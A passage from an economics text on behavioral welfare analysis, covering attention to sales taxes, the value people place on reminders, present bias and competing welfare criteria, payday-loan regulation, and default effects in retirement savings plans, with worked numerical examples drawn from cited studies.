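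Suppose a rule makes both of them check items that are worth 60 cents more than the pre-tax price. Checking takes Ruth 10 cents' worth of effort and saves her an average of 8 cents, so she loses 2 cents an item. Leo gains 39 cents on every taxed item. Nobody could predict this difference from their demand for taxed goods, which is identical.

Other habits, such as rounding a tax down or forgetting it before reaching the register, could produce the same theta. The problem is wider than taxes. In *Demand in the Dark*, Kocourek, Steiner and Stewart (2022) show that if buyers may not know the prices they face, data on prices and demand are consistent with a whole set of values for consumer surplus.

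### Do people pay more attention when more is at stake?

Raising the stakes might separate the explanations. Someone who ignores small taxes to save effort should take more care over large ones, whereas someone who believes that every tax is half its true size should have a theta of 0.5 whatever the amount.

Morrison and Taubinsky tested this with 1,534 people from the 45 American states that have sales taxes. Each person decided whether to buy each of three household products at a range of prices in three online stores, which charged no tax, the person's local sales tax and triple that tax. Some received $16 to spend, and one of their decisions was carried out.

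| | Local tax | Triple tax |
|---|---|---|
| Average theta, prices up to $4.60 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Average theta, all prices | 0.48 | 0.79 |

Theta rose with the dollar amount of the tax, and it mattered little whether a higher price or a higher rate had increased that amount. This helps answer a doubt about Taubinsky and Rees-Jones's earlier experiment, where people might have noticed the triple tax only because it was strange.

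In dollars, though, people didn't ignore less when the tax was higher. On a $10 item, a theta of 0.48 with a 7% tax means ignoring 36 cents, and a theta of 0.79 with a 21% tax means ignoring 44 cents. This is still consistent with attention taking a fixed amount of effort, because in Morrison and Taubinsky's model the amount ignored can grow with the tax until it is large enough to justify that effort.

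Some people overreact to a tax, perhaps because they treat 7% as 10% to make the sum easier. The theory predicts that they too will become more accurate when more is at stake, so their theta should fall toward 1. The evidence for this prediction is weaker. The researchers sorted people into two groups by their choices about one product, then measured theta from the other two products. Tripling the tax raised average theta from 0.25 to 0.64 in the less responsive group. In the more responsive group, it rose from 1.04 to 1.20, slightly further from 1, although the margins of error overlap.

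Morrison and Taubinsky used statistical bounds to find people who overreact because individual estimates were too noisy. They calculate that someone in the sample must have had a theta of at least 2.21 with the local tax, and that someone's theta must have fallen by at least 0.94 when the tax tripled. Allowing for sampling error, the second figure could be as low as 0.16.

So attention responds to incentives, at least among people who underreact, but this doesn't show that they attend the right amount. The man who thinks comparing phone plans takes $6 worth of effort, when it really takes $1 worth, ignores a saving of $5 and looks into a saving of $8. His attention rises with the stakes, but he still misses every saving between $1 and $6.

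### A stricter test, and what passes it

In 2015 Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean set out conditions that a person's choices must meet for some cost of attention to explain them. One condition is that people make the best use of whatever they have learned. If the only possible answers are "red" and "blue", and someone is wrong most of the times they answer "red", they should have answered "blue" in those cases.

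The other condition concerns how people divide their attention between tasks. Suppose a woman answers 80% of questions correctly when the prize is $1 but only 70% when it is $10. On one question of each kind, she earns an average of $0.80 + $7 = $7.80. If she had switched the attention she gave to the two questions, she would have earned $0.70 + $8 = $8.70, or 90 cents more, for the same total effort. Saving effort therefore cannot explain her choices, however burdensome she finds attention. She would have met the condition if she had been more accurate for the larger prize.

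In *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026) applied these conditions to data from earlier experiments. In one, people saw 100 balls and had to say whether 49 or 51 were red. A correct answer earned them a chance of winning money, which ranged from 5% to 95%. They were right 67% of the time at the lowest chance and 75% of the time at the highest, and their choices met both conditions.

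These choices did not fit Sims's version of the theory, which assumes that capacity is fixed, because people with a fixed capacity should have done equally well for every prize. Caplin and colleagues found similar evidence against a fixed capacity when people had to count balls or say which shape appeared most often, but no strong evidence against it when people judged the size of an angle. So people can be more accurate by making more effort on some tasks, but can't or don't on others.

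This affects what c represents. If the man's capacity for attention were fixed, he could study phone plans only by taking attention away from something else, and c would be the value of whatever he then missed. If he can expand that capacity, c is the unpleasantness of the extra mental work.

Researchers can't use Caplin and Dean's conditions to tell whether a person has correctly judged how much effort attention takes. The man who mistakenly expects to spend $6 worth of effort behaves exactly like someone who would need to spend that much, so his choices satisfy the conditions. To find a mental gap, researchers need to compare the effort people expect with the effort attention actually takes.

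### What would people pay for a reminder?

Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues made this comparison in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?* (2023) by studying aids to attention, such as reminders. People who understand their own attention should know what these aids are worth to them.

The researchers looked at how much more people would pay for an aid, such as a reminder, when the reward for the task went up. Checking whether people would pay as much as the aid earns them isn't enough. If a reminder raises someone's chance of earning $10 by 10 percentage points, it earns them $1 on average, but they might reasonably refuse to pay more than 40 cents for it because reminders are annoying.

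Suppose a reminder raises a woman's chance of finishing a survey from 50% to 79%, and the bonus for finishing goes up by $1. The extra dollar is worth an average of 79 cents to her with the reminder and 50 cents without it, so she should now pay 29 cents more for the reminder than before. The emails are equally annoying at either bonus, so the annoyance cancels out. She might also try a little harder for the extra dollar, but if she was already balancing effort against reward, a small adjustment makes almost no difference to her welfare. The general rule is:

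**extra willingness to pay per extra $1 of reward = chance of success with the aid − chance of success without it**

In one experiment, 2,306 online workers could earn a bonus of $3, $4, $11 or $12 by completing a 20-minute survey. The survey opened between two days and six weeks later and stayed open for a week. Before they knew which bonus and delay they would get, participants said what they would pay for three reminder emails in each case. The researchers then randomly assigned most participants either to receive the emails or not, to measure how much the emails helped.

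At the $3 bonus, people would pay an average of 51 cents for reminders that raised their expected earnings by about 87 cents. At $11, they would pay $1.44 for reminders that raised them by about $1.76. Those gaps could just reflect the nuisance of the emails and the time the survey takes. It is harder to explain why people responded so little to a larger bonus. At the lower bonuses, reminders raised completion by 29 percentage points, so an extra dollar of bonus made them worth about 29 cents more, but people would pay only 7 cents more. At the higher bonuses, reminders raised completion by 16 points, and people would pay only 2 cents more for each extra dollar.

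In another experiment, 1,465 people looked at pictures of 100 sums and said whether more of them were right or wrong. They earned between $2 and $4 for a correct answer and could pay for an easier version. For some people, the easier version had only 10 sums. For others, it still had 100, but the split between right and wrong sums was 95 to 5 in one direction or the other, instead of 60 to 40.

| Aid | Should pay more, per extra $1 of reward | Did pay more |
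|---|---|---|
| Reminders, $3 or $4 bonus | 29 cents | 7 cents |
| Reminders, $11 or $12 bonus | 16 cents | 2 cents |
| Fewer sums | 19 cents | 10 cents |
| Clearer majority | 26 cents | −1 cent |

The last two rows come from the first of two rounds. By the second round, everyone had tried both the hard and easy versions, and some had also seen their scores. This experience didn't bring them closer to the right answer. In the second round, an extra dollar raised what people would pay by only 3 cents for both aids. The decline for the shorter task came mostly from people who learned they had done no better on it than on the long one. They seem to have inferred too much from a handful of questions, since the shorter task helped just as much on average in the second round.

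Bronchetti and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 1,373 students and recent graduates on a free eight-week coding course. Each week, participants could click on a link that put three study sessions in their calendar. The researchers paid some participants for making a plan and others for completing the sessions, rather than asking what people would pay. If people value planning correctly, paying $1 for coding should increase planning by as much as paying $1 for planning increases coding. In the first week, the increases were 2.5 and 3.9 percentage points, respectively. The researchers put the overall response at 74% of what it should have been, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out no mistake, and over the full eight weeks the two effects were almost equal.

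### Is that a mental gap?

People could be wrong about a particular aid without being biased in general. Perhaps they know how much reminders usually help but not how much they help with a survey three weeks away. Their guesses would then be too low where reminders work unusually well and too high where they work unusually badly. Bronchetti and colleagues checked this using eight combinations of bonus and delay. In seven of them, people's willingness to pay rose too little. The pattern fits people who start by believing that reminders do nothing and move only 16% of the way toward the truth. That starting point would be reasonable only if reminders often had no effect and sometimes did harm.

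Participants also got the effect of delay backwards. The longer they had to wait for the survey, the more the reminders helped, but the less they would pay for them. Annoyance is unlikely to explain this, because an email is no more annoying in six weeks than in two days.

They are also unlikely to have been too optimistic about how much free time they would have. People who expect to have time for the survey should value remembering it more, so this mistake would lead them to pay too much for reminders.

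The same experiment shows why a response to incentives is weak evidence of good judgment. Reminders made less difference at the higher bonuses, which suggests that people tried harder to remember the survey on their own. That was a sensible response, but they still badly underestimated how much reminders would help them.

This matters for policy because reminders are already cheap and easy to find. If people valued them correctly, anyone who wanted reminders would have set them up, and a government that sent more would mostly create a nuisance. If people undervalue them, there is a case for subsidizing reminders or sending them by default. The strength of that case outside these experiments is less clear, because the sums were small and the researchers had screened out 1,854 people from the survey experiment for failing attention checks. The experiments also test whether people value help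 with attention, which is not quite the same as whether they devote the right amount of attention without help.

### Doing the work once

Even people who are right to ignore something may be better off if somebody else looks into it. Suppose 10,000 customers could each save $5 by changing phone plans, but each would need $6 worth of effort to find this out. None of them is making a mistake by not looking. Then a consumer group spends $2,000 comparing the plans and publishes the answer. If reading it takes 50 cents' worth of effort, each customer gains $4.50, and the total gain after paying for the comparison is $43,000.

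The customers' original choices were sensible but improvable, like the commuter's habit of taking the same route every day. An analyst can therefore decline to treat their renewals as evidence that they prefer the old plan, without claiming that they used bad judgment. This also affects policy, because making the customers compare plans themselves would cost them $10,000 in total, while making the comparison for them helps.

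Price tags that include the tax work the same way. Ruth was right not to check an item worth 60 cents more than its pre-tax price, but a tag with the full price would save her 40 cents on one such item in five, with almost no effort. The store has to work out the total only once for each product.

A group's advice works best when the same answer suits nearly everyone. A sales tax is the same for every shopper, but the best phone plan depends on how much a person calls. Suppose the new plan would cost 3,000 of the customers $10 more instead of saving them $5, and everyone follows the group's advice. Counting the effort of reading the advice, the other 7,000 gain a total of $31,500 and the 3,000 lose the same amount, so the $2,000 the group spent is a net loss. An online calculator that told each customer whether to switch could fix this. If it also cost $2,000 to make, it would be worthwhile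 as long as using it took the average customer less than $3.30 worth of effort.

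## Whose judgment counts when people are present-biased?

Someone who overlooks a tax will usually agree that they got the price wrong once they see the receipt. Present bias is harder to judge because a person can know all the facts and still choose one thing in advance and another when the time comes.

### The beta-delta model

David Laibson popularized the standard model of this conflict in 1997. At each moment, a person adds up the satisfaction, u, that they expect from each period:

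**U = u(now) + β × [δ × u(next period) + δ² × u(the period after that) + ...]**

The factor δ stands for ordinary patience and applies once for each period of delay. The factor β applies only once, to anything in the future. A person may abandon a plan just because time has passed if β is less than 1, but not if β is 1.

Suppose Vera has a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1. She can have 100 units of satisfaction on Saturday or 120 on Sunday. On Friday, both are in the future, so they are worth 70 and 84 to her, and she prefers to wait for Sunday. On Saturday, the 100 is available now and the 120 is still worth only 84, so she takes the 100. She has learned nothing new overnight. (We measure satisfaction rather than dollars because someone who can borrow could choose the larger sum on Sunday and still spend money on Saturday.)

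### Three criteria for one weekend

With this model, economists most often judge welfare by the long-run criterion, which sets β to 1. By this standard, Vera is better off with the 120, and her choice on Saturday is a mistake.

Others apply the Pareto criterion to Vera's "selves" on different days. Her Friday and Sunday selves prefer the 120 and her Saturday self prefers the 100, so neither option counts as better. This criterion usually assumes that each self cares only about the present and the future. Oddly, going hungry all week to feast on the last day would then count as optimal even if Vera had no present bias, because any other plan would take food from the last day's self.

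P*, the unambiguous choice relation, doesn't rank the two options either, since Vera chooses each of them on some occasion. Bernheim and Rangel show that if all choices count, P* ranks one plan above another only if the first has a larger discounted value at the first moment. They calculate the first plan's value by multiplying by both β and δ for every period of delay, and the second's by the ordinary formula, which applies β only once.

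On Friday, the Sunday reward of 120 gets a value of 0.7 × 0.7 × 120 = 58.8, while the Saturday reward of 100 gets 0.7 × 100 = 70. P* would rank the Sunday reward higher only if it were more than about 143.

The repeated β is there because a series of choices can lead a present-biased person away from something that she would always pick in a straight choice. Suppose Vera could have 100 on Saturday or 200 on Monday. She would choose the 200 if asked on Friday (140 against 70) or on Saturday (140 against 100). But suppose the options come in stages:

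- On Friday, she can lock in the 100 for Saturday or wait.
- On Saturday, if she has waited, she can take 99 or wait again.
- On Sunday, if she is still waiting, she can take 141 or hold out for 200 on Monday.

On Sunday she would take the 141, because 200 a day later is worth only 140 to her. She knows this on Saturday, when 141 a day later is worth only 98.7 to her, so she would take the 99. She knows that on Friday too, so she locks in the 100. She has predicted her own behavior perfectly and still ends up with 100 when 200 was available. P* therefore does not rank 100 against 200.

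| Options | Long-run criterion | Pareto criterion across selves | P*, if all choices count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on Saturday or 120 on Sunday | Sunday | Unranked | Unranked |
| 100 on Saturday or 150 on Sunday | Sunday | Sunday | Sunday |
| 100 on Saturday or 200 on Monday | Monday | Monday | Unranked |

P* becomes very demanding over longer periods. If each period is a day and β is 0.95, a reward a month away must be almost five times as large as one available now to rank above it. A reward a year away must be over 100 million times as large. Bernheim and Rangel accept that P* may help with short-term procrastination but not with saving for retirement, unless the analyst excludes some choices.

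### Arguments for the earlier judgment

Those who side with Vera's Friday self usually argue that on Friday the reward is out of reach, so it can't trigger whatever makes people lose self-control. Bernheim and Rangel look for grounds that depend less on psychology.

One argument is coherence. A choice that settles the whole plan at once reflects a single point of view, while a choice made in stages mixes several. Suppose we exclude staged choices, such as the one that left Vera with 100, and she can move small amounts of spending between any two periods, as people with savings can. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the only optimal plan is then the one she would choose at the first moment.

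This happens because two plans that differ on Friday can be compared only on Friday, since one of them is no longer possible by Saturday. For example, one plan provides 100 on Saturday, and another provides 1 on Friday and 118 on Sunday. On Friday, Vera values the first at 70 and the second at 1 + 82.6 = 83.6. Her Saturday self might object but never gets to choose between these plans, so P* ranks the second one higher. The original pair, 100 on Saturday or 120 on Sunday, remains unranked because both options provide nothing on Friday.

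The result is close to the long-run criterion if the first period is short. Vera's Friday self still gives extra weight to Friday, but one day contributes little to her lifetime welfare.

I don't think the theorem shows that people judge better in advance. Bernheim and Rangel explain that the first moment dominates because we don't know how later selves would rank what is already past. An analyst who started on Saturday would also find other plans optimal, including some that Vera would reject on Friday.

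A second argument for the earlier judgment is that Vera would make it more often, since she would choose Sunday's 120 on every day before Saturday. But which judgment is more common again depends on how we count. Many of our daily decisions are about what to do right now, so counting actual decisions instead of days could favor her Saturday judgment.

### The case for the moment itself

The main reply is that people may understand their needs best when those needs are immediate and concrete. When a pleasure or pain is still far off, they may think about it too abstractly. For example, a woman may plan to give birth without anesthetics before she knows what labor feels like. On this view, Vera's Friday self undervalues Saturday.

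As with Norman's two lunch orders, asking Vera which self to follow won't settle this, because she has to answer as one self or the other.

A planner could instead copy whatever Vera would choose at the time the planner acts. The planner would then give her the 120 if deciding on Friday and the 100 if deciding on Saturday. Bernheim finds this peculiar. If the conflict comes from Vera's struggle with self-control, it is hard to see why the planner's schedule should affect her welfare, especially if she doesn't know when the planner decides.

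### Do people want to bind themselves?

Many economists have looked for evidence in people's demand for commitment. A commitment contract might fine someone $80 for missing a gym target and pay nothing for meeting it. A person with no self-control problem gains nothing from such a contract, so people who sign one seem to recognize that they have a problem and to side with their earlier judgment.

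Carrera, Royer and colleagues tested this inference in an experiment with 1,248 people (*Who Chooses Commitment?*, 2022). Many signed contracts to go to the gym more, and they did exercise more. But about half of those who signed also signed contracts to go to the gym less, and the two contracts probably can't both be remedies for the same weakness of will.

Signing up also had little connection with separate measures of whether people were time-inconsistent or thought they were. When the researchers made people more aware of their time inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell. We would expect demand to rise if contracts appealed mainly to people who knew they lacked self-control, although someone who learns that she will probably miss her target also has more reason to fear a fine. Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering the contracts made people worse off, and that a simple payment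 per visit would have achieved the same average increase in exercise more efficiently.

Allcott, Kim and colleagues explain in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2021) that demand for commitment can mislead in both directions. Suppose Vera would value the push from the $80 fine at $10, but has a one-in-four chance of missing the gym because of illness or work. She expects to lose $20 in fines, so she turns the contract down even though she is present-biased.

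Now suppose nobody has a self-control problem and the contract is worth −$5 to everyone, but half of them overestimate its value by $10 and the other half underestimate it by $10. The errors cancel out in the average valuation, which is still −$5, but they raise the share of people who sign from zero to half.

Even people who want commitment may choose it badly. *When Commitment Fails* describes a field experiment in which low-income people could open a savings account with a plan and a penalty that they set themselves. The accounts greatly increased average savings at the bank, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they set penalties too low to keep themselves to the plan.

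### What payday borrowers expect and want

A typical payday loan costs $15 in interest for every $100 borrowed for two weeks, or 391% a year, and most borrowers soon take out another. Critics say the loans trap people in debt, and 18 American states had effectively banned them by 2019. The case for a ban is stronger if borrowers don't expect to borrow again.

In early 2019, Allcott and colleagues surveyed customers at 41 stores of a large lender in Indiana. Their main sample was 1,205 borrowers, with an average loan of $373. On average, these borrowers thought there was a 70% chance that they would take out another payday loan within eight weeks. Among those who received no incentive to stop, 74% borrowed again in that time.

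People who had taken out three or fewer loans from the lender in the past six months, about a quarter of the sample, underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points. More experienced borrowers were right on average. Experts had expected borrowers to underestimate it by more. When the researchers asked 103 academics, regulators and others what borrowers would predict if the true figure was 70%, the average guess was 40%.

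People can correctly predict their behavior without being happy with it. To find out whether borrowers wanted to change, the researchers offered them $100 for going eight weeks without taking out a payday loan, and asked what guaranteed payment they would find equally attractive. Borrowers expected the reward to reduce their chance of borrowing from 70% to 50%.

We can work out what the reward would be worth to someone who was content with their own future choices and didn't mind risk:

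- There is a 30% chance that they would have stayed out of debt anyway. They then gain the full $100, which contributes $30.
- There is a 20% chance that the reward changes their behavior. They then gain somewhere between nothing, if they badly needed the loan, and $100, if they hardly needed it. At an average of $50, this contributes $10.
- There is a 50% chance that they borrow regardless and gain nothing.

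The total is $40, but borrowers valued the reward at $52. They valued a coin flip for $100 at only $42, so they disliked risk and should have valued the reward at less than $40. Their low valuation of the coin flip also makes it less likely that they simply overstated what everything was worth. The extra $12 or more suggests that they wanted to borrow less in the future for its own sake.

The survey described the reward as "extra motivation to stay debt-free", which may have raised its appeal, but it also described the guaranteed money as a way to avoid the pressure to stay debt-free. Borrowers' other answers also suggest that many wanted the motivation. Asked whether they would like extra motivation to avoid payday debt, 54% said "very much" and only 10% said "not at all".

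This method measures an average valuation, so it avoids the problem of counting people who sign a contract by mistake. It can't solve the deeper problem that the borrowers were judging their future loans in advance. We learn that they disagree with what they expect to do, but not which judgment is right.

They also expected the reward to reduce borrowing by 20 percentage points, but it reduced it by only about 4. The test relies on what people believed when they valued the reward, so this error doesn't invalidate it. But it does suggest that people find it much harder to stop borrowing than to want to stop.

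### Would a ban help?

From these answers, Allcott and colleagues estimated that borrowers' average β is between 0.74 and 0.83, depending on how much they dislike risk. Borrowers seem fairly aware of their present bias, since they expect their β to be between 0.76 and 0.87.

The researchers then simulated different regulations and judged them by the long-run criterion. With loans capped at $500, close to Indiana's actual limit, borrowers got 89% to 96% of the benefit that people without present bias would get. Banning the loans or lowering the cap to $400 made borrowers worse off.

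A ban does harm even though borrowers have a self-control problem and would like to borrow less. In the main version of the model, the benefit of a loan comes after borrowing, as with a car repair that lets someone keep getting to work. β then reduces the benefit and the cost of repayment equally, so it doesn't distort the decision to borrow. It does lead people to put off repaying, but a borrower who foresees the delay takes the loan only if it is worth having despite it.

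The researchers also prove that if people correctly foresee their own behavior, present bias can't multiply the cost of repayment by more than 1/β, which is 1.35 for a β of 0.74. Borrowers who never learn to foresee their behavior could lose far more, but the data showed no sign of lasting overoptimism about ordinary borrowing. When the researchers assumed instead that people enjoy the money at once, which does tempt them to borrow too much, the loans still did more good than harm.

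Requiring people to repay after three loans in a row did better, raising welfare in some versions of the model by getting borrowers to repay sooner, as they would have wanted in advance.

The choice of criterion therefore matters less for a ban than one might expect, because the ban fails even by the long-run criterion, which is the most favorable to intervention. Allcott and colleagues think a different criterion would probably make most regulation look worse. The two judgments do conflict over limits on repeat borrowing, which help borrowers carry out their earlier plans by removing an option they would later use. Borrowers were more likely to say such a limit would be bad for them than good, even though most wanted help to stay out of debt.

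The simulations take people's need for a loan as given. A ban might look better if it led people to save for emergencies, but the researchers found no sign that households in states with bans hold more cash. A limit on repeat borrowing might look worse if people responded by taking out several short runs of loans instead of one long one.

### Impatience without any delay

So far we have assumed that β measures a special attraction to the present. Much of the evidence for this comes from choices between sums of money paid at different dates. People demand a lot of extra money to wait a short time, but little more to wait much longer. Economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting, and it usually produces an estimated β below 1.

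In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) tested whether the same pattern would appear if nobody had to wait. They had 500 people value delayed payments, such as $50 in 12 months. The same people also valued immediate payments called "mirrors", such as $50 "shrunk" 12 times by 4% each time. That mirror is worth $50 × 0.96¹², or $30.64, so any other answer is an error.

People valued mirrors too low when there were only a few steps and too high when there were many. To see why this looks like impatience, suppose someone finds the calculation hard and gives an answer halfway between the right one and $25:

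| Times shrunk | Correct value | Answer | Apparent loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $48.00 | $36.50 | 27% |
| 12 | $30.64 | $27.82 | 4.8% |
| 84 | $1.62 | $13.31 | 1.6% |

If each step were a month's delay, an economist would conclude that this person is extremely impatient about the next month and very patient about the next seven years.

In the experiment, apparent impatience fell 86% as fast with mirrors as with real delays. Fitting the beta-delta model to the mirrors gave a β of 0.85, which would normally count as strong evidence of present bias. People's answers to the two kinds of question were also correlated (0.34).

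The dispute over lotteries showed that a resemblance between two tasks doesn't prove that both reflect the same error, but Enke and colleagues have other evidence. When people valued delayed payments, the pattern was only about a tenth as strong in choices they were sure of and repeated when asked again as it was in other choices. It grew stronger when people had to work out the dates or amounts by arithmetic under time pressure. Most of the delayed payments were hypothetical, but the link with uncertainty and inconsistency also appeared when another 500 people chose between food-delivery vouchers that some of them received.

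These results weaken both sides of the argument about whose judgment counts. If steep short-run impatience appears when there is no delay, it can't be evidence that people feel their needs more accurately in the moment. Judging in advance doesn't remove the error either. Enke and Graeber, in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, found that uncertainty about the right answer helps explain why discounting is often hyperbolic even when both dates are in the future. Someone planning calmly may still misjudge the difference between one month and seven years.

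An analyst who set β to 1 would come close to the right values for the mirrors, since the estimated δ was the true 0.96. But this correction would work because people had miscalculated, not because they had given in to temptation. A commitment contract won't correct a calculation error, but showing people the total might. Advice may also affect people who miscalculate differently from people with self-control problems. Enke and Graeber found that people who were nervous about making a mistake were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient.

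Complexity does not explain everything, though. Vera's reversal doesn't depend on how she compares short waits with long ones, because the wait between her two rewards is always one day. In a similar test, Enke and colleagues moved both payments four to six months into the future, and people became somewhat more patient, as present bias predicts. With mirrors, the equivalent change had the opposite effect, and with real delays the effect was no larger among people who were unsure of their answers. This present bias therefore seems real, but it was much smaller than the shape of people's discounting would suggest.

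The difference matters for anyone using β to set a tax. A β of 0.85 would justify a 15-cent tax on a product that does $1 of harm later, yet the mirror tasks produced the same 0.85 without any delay. The payday-loan estimates are less exposed to this problem because they come from borrowers' predictions and their wish to borrow less, rather than from how they compared short and long delays.

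## What do default effects reveal about what people want?

A present-biased person may keep putting off a form until next week, never fill it in, and so end up with the default. Others keep the same default because they like it, hate paperwork or never thought about the choice. An economist who sees only that they all kept the default can't tell these people apart.

The best-known evidence comes from 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many American employers offer and often contribute to. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large health care and insurance company where employees had to sign up for the plan until April 1998. The company then began enrolling new hires unless they declined, and put 3% of their pay into a money market fund. New hires could change the rate or the fund at any time.

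Among new hires who had been at the company for 3 to 15 months, 86% were in the plan. Only 37% of the previous year's hires had joined by the same stage. This comparison puts the old system at a slight disadvantage, because most of the earlier group had become eligible to join only three months before. But even a year later, only 49% of them had joined.

The default also changed how much people saved. About 65% of the new hires contributed exactly 3% of pay, while only 4% of the earlier group did. The extra participants can't explain all of that increase, so the default probably lowered the contributions of some people who would have joined anyway. The average contribution among participants fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%. If we count people outside the plan as contributing nothing, the average rose only from about 2.7% to 3.8%.

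### After the first year

The long-run effect on saving is smaller still. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) estimate that automatic enrollment raises saving by 0.6% of income across nine plans. Their estimate accounts for the fact that employees often change jobs, sometimes before they have earned the right to keep all of the employer's contributions, and withdraw much of their savings when they leave. Some plans also raise the contribution rate automatically over time, but only 39% of employees with this default took the first increase on schedule.

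*Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) uses data from more than 100 American plans and a British survey. After 12 months, automatic enrollment had raised contributions substantially, but after 36 months the average gain was modest. People who have to sign up can make up for a late start by contributing more later. An analyst who looked only at the first year could therefore mistake a delay for a lack of interest in saving.

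### The as-if cost of opting out

Economists often describe inertia as though leaving the default had a price. The as-if cost, γ, is the cost of acting that would explain what a person does, whether or not they really bear it. If u measures how much they like each option, they opt out only when

**u(best option) − u(default) > γ**

Suppose a man earns $40,000 a year, and his employer adds 50 cents for every dollar he contributes to his retirement account, up to 6% of his pay. He would get $1,200 a year from his employer if he contributed 6%. If a dollar in the account is worth a dollar to him and he stays at a default of zero, he is acting as though opting out of the default would cost him at least $1,200.

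*The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov, 2015) estimated these costs at three companies that had changed their default contribution rates. All three matched contributions up to 6% of pay. The number of employees who contributed exactly 6% helped show how strongly people responded to the match, and so how much they valued contributions. The number who stayed at the default showed how much of that value they gave up to avoid choosing another rate.

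In the simplest version of the model, 40% of employees act as though opting out is free. The rest act as though it costs, on average, more than $3,200 for someone earning $40,000. Bernheim and colleagues find it hard to believe that a typical employee would turn down even $100 to avoid choosing a contribution rate.

The estimated cost of opting out of a default depends on how much the analyst thinks people lose by waiting. Choukhmane estimates a cost of only about $250, because the model lets people catch up later, so they lose less by doing nothing now. That is much easier to accept as a real cost, though it is still a lot for filling in a form.

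### How much of the cost is real?

Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, use a welfare weight, π, for the share of the as-if cost that really makes people worse off. For someone who opts out and ends up with option x,

**welfare = u(x) − πγ**

If the paperwork really is as unpleasant as people's behavior implies, π is 1. If they stay with the default purely out of habit, π is 0. If they overestimate the effort, π is between 0 and 1. For someone with present bias who correctly foresees their own behavior, π equals β, the weight they put on the future.

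Knowing why people stay with a default doesn't always tell us π. *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) reports an experiment with employees in Afghanistan in which default enrollment raised participation in a savings account by 40 percentage points. The paper attributes this largely to present bias and to the mental effort of thinking through different savings plans. An analyst who accepts this explanation still has to decide how much that effort matters for welfare.

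The best policy can reverse depending on how much of the apparent cost of opting out is real. Suppose ten employees all act as though opting out costs $1,000, and the default is to contribute 6% of pay. Six want that rate. Three would each gain only $400 from a different rate, so they stay with the default. The last would gain $2,000, so she opts out. The three lose a total of $1,200 by staying, and the employee who opts out bears whatever part of the $1,000 is a real cost.

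Suppose the company instead requires everyone to choose a rate before starting work, a policy known as active choice. All ten get the rate they want, but each bears the real part of the cost.

| Share of the as-if cost that is real (π) | Total loss, 6% default | Total loss, active choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,200 | $0 |
| 0.1 | $1,300 | $1,000 |
| 0.25 | $1,450 | $2,500 |
| 1 | $2,200 | $10,000 |

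Active choice is better if π is below about 0.13. The employees behave the same way whatever π is, so we can't infer π from their behavior. Goldin and Reck prove that, unless everyone wants the same option, the best policy always depends on π when active choice is possible. Active choice is the best policy if π is low enough and the worst if π is high enough.

Active choice is also more useful when people want different things. If all ten employees wanted 6%, a 6% default would suit everyone, and no one would have to opt out. Gabriel Carroll and co-authors had reached a similar conclusion in 2009 for present-biased employees. According to Goldin and Reck, they found that active choice is best when present bias is strong and employees want very different rates, while a default near the middle is best when the bias is weak and employees want similar rates.

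A company can also push people to choose with a default that almost nobody would accept, such as contributing 70% of pay. Goldin and Reck imagine a law taxing away the whole estate of anyone who dies without a will. Such defaults are risky if some people never act. Bernheim and colleagues simulated penalties for staying with the default and found that the best penalty was enormous if everyone eventually responded, but zero if even a small share of employees never did. Requiring an answer before someone starts work avoids this risk.

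### Eight hours of paperwork

Goldin and Reck applied their method to one of the three companies, a food business. They estimated an average as-if cost of $2,028 for employees with the median salary of $40,000. This average includes employees with no cost. Active choice is better than a 6% default only if less than 8% of the average cost, or about $162, is real.

At this salary an hour of work pays about $19, so choosing a contribution rate would have to take more than eight hours to cost $162. Filling in the forms usually takes less than an hour, though comparing the options takes longer and some people may find it especially unpleasant. Goldin and Reck therefore think active choice is probably the better policy.

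But a company that is wrong about π loses much more with active choice. Compared with giving everyone their favorite rate for free, the 6% default costs between $160 and $200 per employee, whatever π is, while active choice costs from nothing to $1,760. The range is wider for active choice because it imposes a cost even on the people who most want to avoid choosing, whereas the people who opt out of a 6% default mostly have low as-if costs. If every value of π were equally likely, the average loss would be about $160 with the default and $920 with active choice. I think treating the values as equally likely gives too much weight to high ones, given how few people would spend even eight hours on the decision.

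The case for active choice also assumes that people choose well when they have to. Economists disagree about how many people save too little. In Goldin and Reck's model, active choice is never the best policy if employees who choose for themselves save less than about $930 for every $1,000 they should save. If the shortfall is very large, the best default is the highest contribution rate the plan allows.

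All these thresholds depend on as-if costs in the thousands of dollars. If Choukhmane's estimate of $250 is closer to the truth, employees also lose less by starting late, so the $162 threshold wouldn't apply.

### Can one default suit every explanation?

Bernheim and colleagues compared several explanations for inertia and asked what assumptions each would need to keep the real cost of opting out at a believable $25 to $30.

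Present bias alone doesn't explain why employees stay with the default. If they foresee their own delays, β would have to be 0.01, far below the estimates for payday borrowers. If they have a more typical β of 0.75 but wrongly expect to act soon, they would have to be 99.7% confident that they will, even after months of delay. Inattention could explain the inertia if people look at their pension only when a great deal is at stake.

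The remaining explanation is anchoring, in which the default pulls people's idea of a good rate toward it. Madrian and Shea concluded from data on the company they studied that some employees may take the default as advice. Researchers can separate anchoring from opt-out costs by looking at rates close to the default. If opting out is costly, people who want 4% will stay at a 3% default, so few people will choose 4%. Anchoring also pulls people toward 3% from rates further away, so it doesn't leave such a gap. When Bernheim and colleagues allowed for anchoring, the average as-if cost fell to $54.

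They consider anchoring the most plausible explanation, but Goldin and Reck are less convinced, because the anchoring model has an extra parameter that would improve its fit in any case. Goldin and Reck also cite evidence from pensions, taxi tips and office thermostats that fewer people choose an option when the default is close to it, as models with opt-out costs predict.

Bernheim and colleagues judged welfare using P*, the unambiguous choice relation, and varied which choices counted. For present bias, for example, they counted both decisions made in advance and those made in the moment.

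| Explanation | Choices that count | Best default for employees |
|---|---|---|
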